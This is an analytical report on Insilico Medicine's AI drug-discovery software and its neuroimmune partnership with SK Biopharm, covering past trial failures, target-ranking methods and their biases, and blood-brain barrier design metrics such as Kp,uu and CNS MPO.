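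In August 2026, the Swiss company AC Immune reported Phase 1 results for its pill ACI-19764 in healthy volunteers. Volunteers tolerated up to 20 mg a day, and the drug reached the fluid around the brain and spinal cord (Pinching, 2026, *AC Immune reports positive phase 1 data for ACI‑19764*). Their blood samples released less interleukin-1 beta as the dose rose. These results are encouraging, but a trial in healthy volunteers cannot show whether the drug reduces inflammation in a diseased brain. Another developer, Olatec Therapeutics, appointed the Parkinson's researcher Caroline Williams-Gray to its clinical advisory board in September (Olatec Therapeutics, 2026).

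### Why promising programs fail

Two groups tested AL002a, an early version of the antibody AL002, in mice with amyloid plaques and got conflicting results. In one study, the mice accumulated less amyloid and did better on memory tests. In the other, researchers also injected tau, a second protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. According to the review *Emerging Alzheimer’s disease therapeutics*, the antibody left the plaques unchanged and increased the spread of tau. Patients have both proteins, so the second experiment may have been closer to the human disease.

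The RIPK1 programs relied partly on mice with a mutation in the SOD1 gene. According to *Protein kinases in neurodegenerative diseases*, blocking RIPK1 in these mice prevented the damage to nerve-insulating cells that normally precedes movement problems. But SOD1 mutations cause only about 2% of human ALS, and patients enter trials after symptoms begin.

Late treatment is also the favored explanation for AL002's failure. Shi argues that activating TREM2 helps clear amyloid early in the disease but may worsen inflammation and tau later, and that some participants may have been treated too late to benefit. The immunologist Marco Colonna and the neurologist David Holtzman have likewise blamed the design of the treatment more than the target. They may be right, but a company can offer this explanation after almost any failure, and it remains a guess until a trial shows that earlier treatment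 works.

Treating people earlier has also failed. People who take anti-inflammatory painkillers seem to develop Alzheimer's disease less often, so researchers gave one of them, naproxen, to older people with a family history of the disease but no cognitive disorder. It had no effect on progression and caused side effects, according to *Human Microglial Molecular Alterations in Aging and Alzheimer’s Disease*. Starting early is not enough by itself, though a drug more selective than naproxen might do better.

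Selecting patients by how much inflammation they have may be more useful. The HERCULES subgroup results suggest this, as do results from BioVie (2026), which tested the anti-inflammatory drug bezisterim in early Parkinson's disease. BioVie reported that movement and other symptoms improved among patients who had raised inflammation at the start. However, subgroup results are often not repeated in the next trial, and BioVie has a commercial interest in this result.

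It is also hard to tell how well a drug acted on its target in the brain. Researchers found DNL747 in spinal fluid but measured its effect on RIPK1 in blood cells, where it blocked about 82% of the enzyme's activity in Alzheimer's patients and 66% in ALS patients. Inhibition in the brain could have been lower. Without a direct measure there, a trial's failure could mean that the target was wrong or that too little of the drug reached it.

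AL002's developers had better evidence that their antibody acted on its target. In spinal fluid, levels of a loose fragment of TREM2 fell and levels of another protein, osteopontin, rose. Yet *Microglial Therapeutic Potential in Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that the antibody's concentration in spinal fluid was only about 0.07% to 0.28% of that in blood. Shi also suggests that the loose fragment may be beneficial, so lowering it could have offset some of the drug's benefit. The protein changes therefore don't establish that the drug's effect on the brain was large enough or beneficial.

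Liver injury has occurred with both BTK and RIPK1 inhibitors, and laboratory tests do not reliably predict it. Giovannoni reports that tolebrutinib and one of its breakdown products were directly toxic to small clusters of human, rat and dog liver cells only at about 1,000 times the peak concentration in patients. He suspects that the patient's immune system attacks the liver, and researchers have not found a way to predict who is at risk. A problem that affects one patient in several hundred can easily go unnoticed until Phase 3, when a company has already spent most of the money.

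### Where the approach has worked

Doctors already have many effective immune drugs for relapsing multiple sclerosis. Ocrelizumab cut relapses by nearly half compared with interferon, an older treatment. Pills have also worked, including fingolimod, which the FDA approved in 2010. It keeps many T and B cells in the lymph nodes and so out of the brain.

Neuromyelitis optica is a rare disease that damages the optic nerves and spinal cord. Most patients have antibodies against a protein on astrocytes, and these antibodies activate complement, a group of blood proteins that destroys cells. Eculizumab blocks complement, and in its main trial 3% of patients on the drug relapsed, compared with 43% on placebo.

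In these diseases the immune attack is a main cause of the damage, and a drug can stop much of it from outside the brain. Trials in relapsing disease also tend to produce results sooner. In Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and ALS, immune activity may be only one of several contributors, and the drug usually has to act inside the brain. Insilico's definition of neuroimmune disorders includes both groups, so the partnership's chances depend heavily on which group its three targets belong to. A target for relapsing disease would have much better precedents but would also face many more established competitors.

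## How Insilico's software chooses and checks a target

PandaOmics, the part of Pharma.AI that ranks and checks targets, usually starts with a disease and ranks thousands of human genes by how promising their proteins look as targets. SK Biopharm and Insilico seem to have settled on three targets before signing, so they may need little ranking unless they add more.

The software can also start from a target and rank the diseases in which a drug against it seems most likely to succeed, according to Insilico Medicine's *PandaOmics Version 4.0* (2023). The same version automatically generates a report on the evidence linking a gene to a disease, and on practical questions such as whether chemists could make a drug against the gene's protein. Both functions could be useful to SK Biopharm, which hopes that its three targets will extend to several diseases. They rely on the same kinds of data and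 scores as target discovery, and share its weaknesses.

### From raw data to a ranked list

According to Insilico Medicine's website, PandaOmics draws on 1.3 million disease-specific samples, 47 million publications, 5.5 million patents, 3.2 million research grants and nearly a million clinical trial records. The samples hold "omics" data, measurements of thousands of genes or proteins at once. These measurements can show, for example, which genes are unusually active in diseased tissue.

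Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing AI for the Identification and Validation of Novel Therapeutic Targets*, give a clear account of the scoring. They were looking for targets in endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. PandaOmics gave each gene 23 scores between 0 and 1, and a higher score meant a stronger predicted link to the disease. A study of a rare kidney disorder, *Lysosomal cystine export regulates mTORC1 signaling*, names most of the scores, which fall into four groups:

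| Kind of score | Number | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular | 13 | Gene activity in patients and controls, genetic variants, networks of interacting proteins, experiments that switch genes off or raise their activity |
| Text | 4 | How much has been written about the gene and the disease, and whether interest is growing |
| Funding | 3 | Research grants |
| Expert opinion | 3 | The standing of the researchers and journals that publish on the gene |

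To calculate the expression score, PandaOmics compares each gene's activity in patients and controls, repeats the comparison in every suitable dataset and combines the results. A gene that is twice as active in patients in ten datasets out of eleven will score well, unlike one that is raised in some datasets and lowered in others.

Other molecular scores use networks. One follows a guided random walk through a map of known links between genes and diseases, and gives higher scores to genes that the walk often reaches from the disease being studied. Another uses matrix factorization, a method also used to recommend films. If two diseases share many genes, a gene linked to only one of them becomes a candidate for the other.

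The overall ranking gives all 23 scores equal weight, although users can switch any of them off. Filters then remove unsuitable genes. The druggability filter checks whether the gene's protein belongs to a family that drugs can usually act on, and whether any small molecule already binds to it. For safety, PandaOmics checks whether the gene is essential to life and whether drugs against its protein have already been in trials. It measures novelty mainly by how many papers discuss the gene.

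The software produces a shortlist, and people make the final choice. Liu and colleagues narrowed the field to 1,656 genes, took the top 50 from each of two differently weighted lists, and chose two new targets, GBP2 and HCK. Reducing the activity of either gene shrank the abnormal growths in mice, though each group had only five mice. *AI-Driven Drug Target Screening Platform Identified Oncogene CACNA2D1 Activated by Enhancer Infestation*, a study of nasopharyngeal cancer, started from PandaOmics's top 100 and applied four more tests, including whether the gene was active in the cancer cells themselves and not just in the cells around them. This further selection makes it hard to know how much the software contributed when a project succeeds.

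In March 2026, Insilico launched PandaClaw, an AI agent that carries out biological analyses on request. Insilico Medicine (2026) presents it as the successor to ChatPandaGPT, a 2023 tool for asking questions about the scientific literature. PandaClaw combines Insilico's data and a library of analysis methods with an agent modeled on how biologists work. Insilico does not appear to have published a technical paper on PandaClaw, so it is unclear whether the agent improves the choice of targets or only speeds up the analysis.

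### Testing the rankings on past data

Insilico tests its scores with a method it calls a "time machine". Researchers train a model only on data from before a chosen year, then count how many of its top-ranked genes became targets in clinical trials after that year. *Identification of Therapeutic Targets for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Using PandaOmics* (Pun, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

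Suppose there are 20,000 genes, and drugs against 100 of them later enter trials for a disease. The model's top 50 includes 10 of the 100. The calculation is:

- Share of later trial targets in the list: 10 ÷ 50 = 20%
- Share among all genes: 100 ÷ 20,000 = 0.5%
- Enrichment: 20% ÷ 0.5% = 40

The list is therefore 40 times better than chance. A random list of 50 genes would contain 0.25 targets on average, and the probability of it containing 10 or more is less than one in a trillion. Pun and colleagues express enrichment as a base-2 logarithm, which would be about 5.3 here. The list would still have missed 90 of the 100 targets, and 40 of its 50 genes would not have reached trials.

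A target can also enter a trial without leading to a drug that helps patients. At the industry's usual failure rate, ten correct picks might lead to one approved drug. TREM2 in Alzheimer's disease and RIPK1 in ALS would count as correct answers in this test, even though the drugs aimed at them failed.

The test may partly measure how well the software predicts what companies will do. Drug companies read the same papers and follow the same grants that PandaOmics uses to calculate its scores. If a gene becomes fashionable, its text scores rise and a trial becomes more likely, whether or not the biology supports it as a target.

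A stricter test is whether software can predict which programs get past Phase 2. Czech, Wojdyla and colleagues tried this in *Clinical Advancement Forecasting*, using evidence labeled by date. The top 2% of their target-disease pairs were as much as four to five times as likely to advance beyond Phase 2. Their method was 1.5 to 2 times as effective as a combined score from Open Targets, a public database of evidence linking genes to diseases. They worked at another company, Related Sciences, so we can't infer from their result how PandaOmics would do. But it suggests that software can predict advancement past Phase 2, which is a closer measure of benefit than the start of a trial.

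Insilico cannot yet give its own success rate. Feng Ren told investors in August 2026 that no AI-developed drug had finished Phase 3 or won approval, according to *直击业绩会* (甄, 2026), a report in China's National Business Daily. Ren expects AI to improve the odds of success, but said more clinical results were needed to confirm this. Rentosertib, whose target PandaOmics proposed, will be an important early case.

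### The ALS study

Pun and colleagues' own study is probably the most relevant published example for SK Biopharm because they used PandaOmics to look for targets in a nervous system disease. Eleven of the 20 authors worked at Insilico, and another, Merit Cudkowicz, also led the failed RIPK1 trial.

They used two kinds of data. The first was gene activity in brain and spinal cord tissue, mostly taken after death, with 237 samples from patients and 91 from controls. The second came from motor neurons, the cells that ALS destroys. A research consortium had grown these from the blood cells of 135 patients and 31 healthy people.

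To find well-supported targets, the researchers used all the molecular and text scores, plus one funding score and two expert scores. To find novel ones, they used only the molecular scores. They considered safety, earlier trials and how consistently each gene's activity changed, then chose 28 genes from the top-50 lists, 17 of them well supported and 11 novel.

The test used fruit flies carrying a repeated stretch of DNA that, in people, is the most common inherited cause of ALS. This repeat makes the flies' eyes degenerate. The researchers reduced the activity of the fly version of each gene and examined the eyes after 15 days. They had no suitable flies for two of the 28 genes.

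| Effect on the eye of turning the gene down | Number of genes |
|---|---|
| Strong improvement | 9 |
| Moderate improvement | 9 |
| Slight improvement | 2 |
| No change | 4 |
| More degeneration | 2 |

Turning the gene down gave a strong or moderate improvement for 18 of the 26 genes (69%). Eight of the nine strongest results were new. Two of those eight, KCNB2 and KCNS3, correspond to the same fly gene, so one experiment counts twice.

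Pun and colleagues did not report how often randomly chosen genes, or genes from a simpler ranking, would have helped, so the 69% success rate does not show how much PandaOmics added. It would have added little if half of all druggable genes had some effect in these flies, but a great deal if only 5% did.

Some of the fly results also conflicted with the patient data. Neurons from patients with inherited ALS had less of the protein made by PPP3CB, which might suggest a drug to raise it, but turning the gene down protected the flies. Turning down P2RY14 also helped the flies, although the gene was already less active in six of seven comparisons for ALS without a known inherited cause. The software may have found genes that matter in ALS, but a drug developer also has to know whether to block or boost a protein. Alector faced the same question with TREM2.

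Flies would be a poorer test for SK Biopharm's program because they have no T cells or B cells, so they cannot reproduce much of what happens in a human neuroimmune disease. Lab-grown human microglia, or mice with a working immune system, would be more informative, although results in mice have also been misleading in this field.

### TargetPro and its benchmark

Insilico's newer system, TargetPro, replaces the equal weights with learned ones. It trains on targets that have already reached clinical trials to identify which of 22 PandaOmics scores are most useful in each of 38 diseases, including neurological and immune ones. A companion system, TargetBench, compares TargetPro with other methods by counting how many of each method's top-ranked genes are known clinical targets.

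Insilico Medicine (2025) reported that TargetPro scored 71.6%, which would be about 36 known targets on a list of 50 genes. General language models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 15% and 40%, and Open Targets scored just under 20%. Insilico first described TargetPro as two to three times better than the language models. In an April 2026 update, the company gave a range of 1.7 to 5.5 times (Insilico Medicine, 2026), which fits the published scores better.

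The comparison favors TargetPro in at least two ways. It was trained specifically to recognize clinical targets, unlike the general models. Much stronger models have also replaced the language models that Insilico named in 2025. A current model with access to the same databases might come much closer to TargetPro's performance.

Finding known targets is also easier than predicting new ones. A protein that companies are already testing in patients has usually been the subject of many papers, and TargetPro uses both papers and trial records. Its 71.6% figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that a new suggestion will work, or even enter a trial. The figure is also an average across all the disease groups, and Insilico's announcements don't include a separate one for neurological disease.

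Insilico also reported that 95.7% of the novel targets TargetPro suggested were proteins with a known three-dimensional structure, and 46% were already targets of drugs approved for other diseases. "Novel" here mostly means new to the disease. This could help SK Biopharm, since chemists can start sooner on a protein whose shape they know, but its competitors could do the same.

In the April update, Insilico announced second versions of both systems, covering 100 diseases. The new benchmark also rates targets on commercial potential and on how well researchers understand how a drug would work. Both are reasonable for a company to consider, but neither makes a target more likely to be right.

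### Famous genes and scarce brain tissue

A widely studied gene will have more papers, grants and known links to disease than an obscure one. With all 23 scores switched on, ten of them, or 43% of the total weight, depend on text, funding or reputation. Suppose an obscure gene scores 0.8 on each molecular measure and 0.1 on each of the other ten, while a famous gene scores 0.5 on each molecular measure and 0.9 on each of the others. If the overall score is a simple average, the famous gene ranks higher, with 0.67 against 0.50, even though the molecular evidence for it is weaker.

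TargetPro does not remove this bias. Insilico found that TargetPro's two most influential scores in every disease group were "attention", a text score, and matrix factorization, which relies on known links between genes and diseases.

Users can switch off the text scores. *PRMT5 inhibition has a potent anti-tumor activity against adenoid cystic carcinoma* left them out because scientists knew so little about that cancer. Liu and colleagues also used molecular scores alone to find GBP2 and HCK, which no earlier endometriosis papers had pointed to. Leaving out the text scores reduces the bias toward well-studied genes but probably doesn't eliminate it, because those genes also have more connections in the networks behind some of the molecular scores.

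The shortage of human brain tissue is harder to fix because doctors rarely take brain samples from living people with a degenerative disease. Surgeons do remove endometriosis tissue from living patients, and Liu and colleagues had 437 patient samples to analyze, plus stored tissue in which to check the results. In the ALS study, three of the 12 tissue comparisons had only three patient samples each. Some of the larger comparisons used different brain regions from the same dataset, so the 237 samples probably came from fewer than 237 people.

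Tissue taken after death also shows the disease at its end. Pun and colleagues found strong immune activity in tissue from patients with inherited ALS, but acknowledged that it might reflect late disease or "a general phenomenon in the dying brain". The laboratory-grown neurons avoid that problem, but they were only 32 days old and grew without immune cells. A company looking for a neuroimmune target therefore has to rely heavily on post-mortem tissue, where it is hardest to tell whether immune activity is a cause of the disease or a result of it.

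### Correlation, cause and genetic evidence

A gene can be more active in patients because it drives the disease, because the body is responding to the damage, or because the sample contains a different mixture of cells. PTPRC, one of the strongest results in the flies, illustrates the last possibility. White blood cells make a lot of its protein, so if more of them have entered a patient's spinal cord, PTPRC activity will rise in the sample even if no individual cell has changed.

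The 2026 review *Target discovery and drug design in the era of artificial intelligence* warns that differences between cells often confound gene-activity data, especially when researchers measure a whole piece of tissue at once. It concludes that no single type of data can identify the causes of disease with high confidence. Measuring one cell at a time helps reduce this confounding. Combining several types of data, as PandaOmics does, helps more generally, but only if they don't share an error. For example, a gene can stand out in ten datasets from late-stage tissue when it is merely responding to damage.

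Inherited variants offer better evidence of cause because people have them from conception, so the disease cannot have produced them. If people with a variant that weakens a protein develop a disease less often, a drug that blocks the protein has a reasonable chance of helping. Such a variant also shows whether a drug should block the protein or increase its activity.

Past drug programs support this reasoning. Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that programs with human genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to market as those without it. The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene. If 8% of programs without genetic support succeeded, about 21% of those with it would. Most would still fail, but few other facts known before a trial change the odds as much.

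PandaOmics includes genetic evidence, and version 4.0 improved the scores that use it. But when the 23 scores are weighted equally, even a very strong genetic finding has limited influence, because it affects only a few of them. The filters can also remove the genes with the best evidence. In the ALS study, they excluded three of the best-known ALS genes, TARDBP, C9orf72 and FUS, because their proteins did not belong to any druggable class. Pun and colleagues left out a fourth, SOD1, because its role was already well established. SOD1 has since become the target of an approved ALS drug, tofersen, which reduces production of the protein and is not a small molecule.

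Genetic evidence also has limits. Variants in those four genes explain 48% of inherited ALS but only 5% of ALS in patients with no family history, who make up about nine in ten. Alector's TREM2 antibody failed despite unusually good genetic support. Genetic evidence can identify the right protein without showing when in the disease to treat or whether enough of a drug will reach the brain.

SK Biopharm has so far not disclosed how many of the three targets have support from human genetics. Doing so would give investors a better idea of the company's chances without naming the targets.

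## How the molecules are designed, tested and made to reach the brain

Once the partners have a target, Insilico's chemists design a molecule to act on it using Chemistry42, the part of Pharma.AI that proposes and scores new small molecules. The molecules for SK Biopharm must also reach the brain, and whether they will is often harder to predict than whether they will fit the target.

Insilico launched its Chemistry42 software in 2020. In the paper *Chemistry42* (2023), Ivanenkov, Polykovskiy and seven colleagues, all at Insilico, described in detail how it works. By 2023, more than 20 drug companies had used the software.

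### From a protein to a list of designs

If the protein's three-dimensional structure is known, the software looks for pockets where a small molecule could fit, and the chemist picks one. If the structure is unknown, the chemist can enter a molecule known to bind to the protein, and the software looks for new molecules with a similar shape and features.

The chemist then sets the requirements, which often include a pharmacophore, a map of the contacts the molecule has to make with the protein. For rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug, the map required only a hydrogen bond at one place in the protein's pocket and a water-repelling group at another, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The software also gave lower scores to designs that fell outside set ranges for size, greasiness and other properties, or that looked too hard to make.

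More than 40 generative models then propose molecules in parallel. Some spell out each molecule as a string of characters, much as a language model produces text. Others assemble it as a network of atoms or a three-dimensional shape. Chemistry42 checks the designs as they come in:

| Question | How the software checks |
|---|---|
| Does it fit the target? | Predicts the shapes the molecule can take, places it in the pocket and estimates how tightly it binds |
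| Does it contain a troublesome group? | Applies more than 460 rules against reactive, unstable or potentially toxic structures |
| Does it resemble drugs for this kind of protein? | Compares it with a map built from more than 800,000 molecules of known activity |
| Can chemists make it? | Splits it into pieces and looks for them among about 200,000 common ingredients |
| Is it new? | Measures how similar it is to known molecules |

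The scores go back to the generative models, which then become more likely to produce molecules like the best ones so far, a form of reinforcement learning. Chemists can give one requirement more weight, usually at the expense of another. The designs generally stop improving after about 72 hours. The software ranks them, and the chemists decide which to make. Ivanenkov and colleagues estimate that an average user gets one to five molecules worth making from a first run, and an expert gets 10 to 20.

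Insilico has since added more tools to Chemistry42, according to its product page, *Design and optimize small molecules with Generative AI and Physics-based methods*. The software now predicts how the body will absorb, break down and excrete a molecule. It also predicts how well a molecule avoids proteins other than its target (selectivity), though the page mentions this only for kinases, a large family of enzymes.

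Another tool uses physics to calculate how a small change in a molecule's structure would affect binding. These calculations are commonly wrong by about 1 kilocalorie per mole, a fivefold error in binding strength, so chemists still have to make the molecule and measure how strongly it binds.

### Two rounds on a cancer target

Ivanenkov and colleagues describe a project on CDK20, a kinase that PandaOmics had identified as a promising target in liver cancer. The team had no experimental structure of the protein and no known inhibitor to start from, so they used a structure predicted by AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding software.

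The team targeted the pocket where the enzyme binds ATP. They required designs to make a contact that many kinase drugs make, and excluded those that looked like existing inhibitors of related enzymes. Chemistry42 produced 8,918 designs. The team simulated how the molecules would sit in the pocket, inspected the results by eye, and kept 54, of which they made seven.

One of the seven compounds bound tightly enough to be a usable starting point, with a dissociation constant of 8.9 micromolar. This is the concentration at which half of the protein molecules have the compound attached, so a lower number means tighter binding. A drug usually has to bind far more tightly.

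In the second round, the team kept the core of that hit and let the software vary the groups attached to it. They selected six more molecules. Two bound much more tightly, at 210 and 375 nanomolar (nM; 1,000 nM is 1 micromolar). The 210 nM molecule was about 42 times as strong as the original hit.

This is good progress for 13 molecules, although the best compound was still some way from being a drug. There was no comparison with chemists working without the software, who might have done as well. Kinases are also an easy case, because the scoring tools can be trained on the thousands of kinase inhibitors that chemists have already made. There would be less data for an unfamiliar immune target.

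An earlier project had more data to work from. In 2018, a forerunner of Chemistry42 was trained on known inhibitors of another kinase, DDR1. Chemists had made and tested six of its designs by day 35. The best blocked half of the enzyme's activity at 10 nM, while two had no effect on it.

A full program repeats this cycle many times and, at Insilico, usually covers 60 to 200 molecules. Chemists test each batch for binding, then for its effect in cells and for how quickly liver enzymes break it down. The better compounds go on to animal tests. The team can train Chemistry42's models on the results before the next round. Insilico pays contract research companies to do some of the laboratory work, Feng Ren told 甄. It has also introduced LabClaw, an operating system for automated laboratories.

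### Getting past the blood-brain barrier

In most organs, small molecules can pass between the cells that line the blood vessels. In the brain, tight junctions seal those gaps, so a drug usually has to pass through the cells. About 98% of small molecules do not enter brain tissue, according to Tiwari, Mądra-Gackowska and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Structural Thresholds for Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability Derived from Experimental logBB Measurements*.

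To get through a cell, a molecule has to dissolve in the cell's fatty outer membrane. Small, fairly greasy molecules do this best. Polar groups, which attract water, slow a molecule down, yet chemists often need them to hold the drug in its target's binding pocket. Making the molecule greasier to compensate can cause other problems, because greasy drugs tend to dissolve poorly in water, stick to many proteins and break down quickly in the liver.

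The barrier's cells also have pumps that push many drugs back into the blood. The best known are P-glycoprotein and breast cancer resistance protein (BCRP). A molecule can cross the membrane easily and still reach only low levels in the brain because a pump removes it almost as fast as it enters.

Chemists can test for this before they use animals. They grow a layer of cells that make one of the pumps and measure how fast the drug crosses in each direction. If it crosses three times as fast in the direction the pump works, it has an efflux ratio of 3, and the pump is probably acting on it. The chemists may then remove a hydrogen-bond donor (usually a hydrogen attached to nitrogen or oxygen) or hide it inside the molecule, but they have to check that the new version still binds to the target.

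### Why only free drug counts

In the blood, many drug molecules stick to proteins. In the brain they stick to fats and proteins. Only the unbound, or free, molecules can act on the target, so the most useful measure of brain exposure compares free drug on the two sides:

**Kp,uu = unbound drug in the brain ÷ unbound drug in plasma**

A Kp,uu of 1 means that free drug settles at the same level in the brain and in plasma, which is blood without its cells. A value well below 1 usually means that pumps are removing the drug from the brain.

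Suppose a drug reaches 1,000 nM in plasma, where 95% of it is bound, and 500 nM in the brain, where 98% is bound.

| | Plasma | Brain | Brain ÷ plasma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total drug | 1,000 nM | 500 nM | 0.5 |
| Share unbound | 5% | 2% | |
| Unbound drug | 50 nM | 10 nM | **0.2** |

Based on the total figures, the brain appears to get half as much drug as the blood, but it gets only one-fifth as much of the drug that can work.

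If free drug in the brain must reach 30 nM to work, this dose supplies only a third of that. Tripling the dose would be enough if all levels rose in proportion. But free drug in plasma would rise from 50 to 150 nM, exposing the liver and heart to five times the level required in the brain. If liver damage began at 100 nM, no dose would be both safe and effective.

The chemists could instead redesign the molecule to avoid the pumps. If that raised its Kp,uu to 0.6, the original dose would give 30 nM in the brain. They could also make the drug three times as potent, so that 10 nM would be enough.

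Reducing how much of the drug sticks to brain tissue would not help. If binding in the brain fell from 98% to 96% and Kp,uu stayed at 0.2, free drug would still be 10 nM, while total drug in the brain would drop to 250 nM. The total ratio would fall to 0.25 even though the drug worked just as well. A high total level can also mislead, because a greasy molecule can reach a high total level in the brain while very little of it is free.

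Loryan, Reichel and colleagues surveyed practice at 14 mostly large drug companies for *Unbound Brain-to-Plasma Partition Coefficient, Kp,uu,brain* (2022). Companies with a cutoff generally set it between 0.3 and 0.5 and counted a drug as brain-penetrant if its Kp,uu was higher. A drug at 0.2 could still go forward if it was potent and safe enough at the required dose. The respondents also wrote the paper and specialized in this measurement, so their enthusiasm for it is not surprising, but the reasoning behind it is sound.

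Most of the companies estimated free drug in the brain indirectly. They measured the total drug in a rodent's brain, then tested the drug in ground-up brain tissue to estimate how much was free. Studies typically used two or three animals. Only two companies used microdialysis, in which a fine probe samples the fluid between brain cells.

Researchers cannot easily do any of this in people, so they often measure the drug in spinal fluid. That works well for drugs that cross easily and avoid the pumps, though free plasma levels would give much the same result. Spinal fluid is least reliable for drugs that the pumps remove, which are the ones researchers most need to measure.

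### Scoring a molecule for the brain

Many chemists use the CNS multiparameter optimization (CNS MPO) score to get some idea of a molecule's brain exposure before they make it. Wager and colleagues developed the score from 119 CNS drugs and 108 clinical candidates. It gives a molecule up to one point for each of six properties. The table shows the original limits and a made-up molecule that scores 4.5. Values between the limits earn part of a point.

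| Property | Full point | No points | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greasiness (ClogP) | 3 or less | Above 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Greasiness at the acidity of blood (ClogD) | 2 or less | Above 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Molecular weight, in daltons | 360 or less | Above 500 | 430 | 0.5 |
| Polar surface area, in square ångströms | 40 to 90 | 20 or less, or above 120 | 75 | 1 |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | 0 | 4 or more | 2 | 0.5 |
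| Basicity (pKa) | 8 or less | Above 10 | 9 | 0.5 |

Chemists usually aim for a score of at least 4. About 74% of marketed CNS drugs reach that level, according to *Experimental and Computational Methods to Assess Central Nervous System Penetration*, so a strict cutoff would have rejected roughly a quarter of them. The same review notes that different software can give one molecule quite different scores, and that the score depends heavily on greasiness, which accounts for two of the six properties. The score also does not directly test whether pumps act on a molecule, so the example molecule could score 4.5 and barely enter the brain.

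Tiwari and colleagues checked the score against 1,058 compounds with measured brain levels. They rated each rule on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. CNS MPO got 0.625, although they had to approximate it because they lacked some of the data. Polar surface area alone did better, at 0.731, with a cutoff of about 67 square ångströms. The example molecule, at 75, would fail that test.

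They also proposed a stricter rule that adds a limit of one hydrogen-bond donor. Of the compounds that passed, 96.6% entered the brain, a modest improvement on the 87.9% of all the compounds that did. Tiwari and colleagues counted a compound as entering the brain if its total level there was at least a tenth of its level in blood. The drug in the Kp,uu example would easily meet this threshold, although it might be useless at a safe dose.

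The score is therefore reasonable for sorting designs but a poor basis for choosing a candidate. Wager and colleagues also intended it as a guide to good CNS drugs in general, so it may still be useful even if it predicts brain entry poorly.

### ISM8969, Insilico's test case

Insilico has already used Chemistry42 to design a drug meant to reach the brain, ISM8969. It is a pill that blocks the inflammatory protein NLRP3. Insilico named it a preclinical candidate in December 2024 and is developing it for Parkinson's disease.

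The published animal results are encouraging but limited. Insilico Medicine (2025) tested the drug in a mouse model of Parkinson's disease, measuring how much the mice moved around an open space, how long they stayed on a rotating rod and how strongly they gripped. Movement improved more at higher doses. At 20 milligrams per kilogram, the improvement was statistically significant and the mice moved almost as well as healthy ones.

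The usual conversion by body surface area makes that about 100 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person. That is a practical amount for a pill, although the right human dose could be quite different.

Insilico did not give the number of mice, the size of the improvement or the method used to produce the disease. It calls the drug's entry into the brain "robust", but its announcements include no Kp,uu or potency figure. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate whether a safe dose puts enough free drug in the brain to block NLRP3. The improvement in the mice is indirect evidence that some of the drug reaches the brain.

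Hygtia Therapeutics, founded only in August 2025, bought its half of the rights in January 2026. It agreed to pay $10 million upfront and up to $66 million in total, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Insilico runs Phase 1, and Hygtia takes over after that. Hygtia presumably saw more data than the public has, so its payment is some evidence that the molecule is promising.

The FDA cleared the drug for human trials that month, as Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 23 January. The first person received a dose in Australia in June, according to Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能完成AI驱动的NLRP3抑制剂ISM8969 I期临床试验首例人体给药* (2026), published five days before the SK Biopharm deal. By July, Chinese regulators had also cleared the drug (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

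The Phase 1 trial is due to enroll 80 healthy volunteers and 20 obese adults at risk of cardiovascular disease. Some will take a single dose and others repeated doses, with later groups receiving higher doses than earlier ones. Participants and doctors will not know who is taking a placebo. The trial will measure the drug's safety, how the body handles it and its effects.

Participants do not need to have Parkinson's disease. The obese group may be useful because obesity often causes mild, lasting inflammation, so a fall in inflammatory markers would be easier to see than in healthy people. This group would also help Insilico judge whether the drug could treat disease outside the brain. But a fall in blood markers would not show that the drug had made microglia less active.

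The trial notice does not mention spinal fluid. If Insilico does not sample it, the trial will provide little evidence of whether the drug gets into the human brain. AC Immune has reported finding its own NLRP3 inhibitor in volunteers' spinal fluid. Insilico does not appear to have published any results from the ISM8969 trial as of early December 2026.

Insilico has also designed an NLRP3 inhibitor, ISM5059, to stay out of the brain. BioWorld reported in February 2026 that the company had named it a preclinical candidate. If animal measurements confirm that one drug enters the brain and the other does not, Insilico's chemists can evidently control brain exposure for at least this target. Insilico could show this simply by publishing the two drugs' Kp,uu values side by side.

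### Where the method breaks down

Chemistry42 can check designs against more than 800,000 molecules of known activity, but data on free drug in the brain are much scarcer. Studies have covered between 81 and 1,121 compounds each, according to *The Trends and Future Prospective of In Silico Models*. Each measurement requires animals and takes time. One early model explained only about 45% of the variation in Kp,uu.

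Newer models may do better, but the same shortage affects them. For example, Gülave, van den Maagdenberg and colleagues (2025) trained the model in *Prediction of the Extent of Blood–Brain Barrier Transport Using Machine Learning* on values from rats, whose pumps do not always behave like human ones. Ivanenkov and colleagues describe no score for brain exposure in Chemistry42, although users can add their own. Insilico may well have built one since.

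Even a fairly accurate model passes many bad designs when good ones are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 designs would reach the brain well. A model that correctly passes 80% of them and wrongly passes 10% of the others would pass 160 good designs and 980 bad ones, so only 14% of the designs it passed would be good. The feedback loop can make this worse because it steers the generative models toward whatever scores well, including molecules that score well only because of the scoring model's errors.

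Some high-scoring molecules are also impractical to make. Even if suppliers sell every piece of a design, the reaction meant to join two of them may fail or produce the wrong mirror image of the molecule. Newer software uses retrosynthesis, which works backwards from the finished molecule to a full recipe. *Target discovery and drug design in the era of artificial intelligence* treats this step as essential. Chemistry42 now does it with a collection of 300,000 ingredients.

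This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In *TANGO*, Guo and Schwaller (2026) still described one version of the problem, designing a molecule that meets several goals and that chemists can make from specified ingredients, as "an unaddressed challenge." In the DDR1 project, chemists manually judged how easily they could make each of 40 designs, then picked six. A design that takes four months to make is of little use in a program meant to take 12 to 18 months.

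Toxicity is even harder to predict. Chemistry42's rules can reject molecules with chemical groups that have caused problems before, but many toxic drugs contain no such group. No software is known to reliably predict liver injuries like those caused by tolebrutinib.

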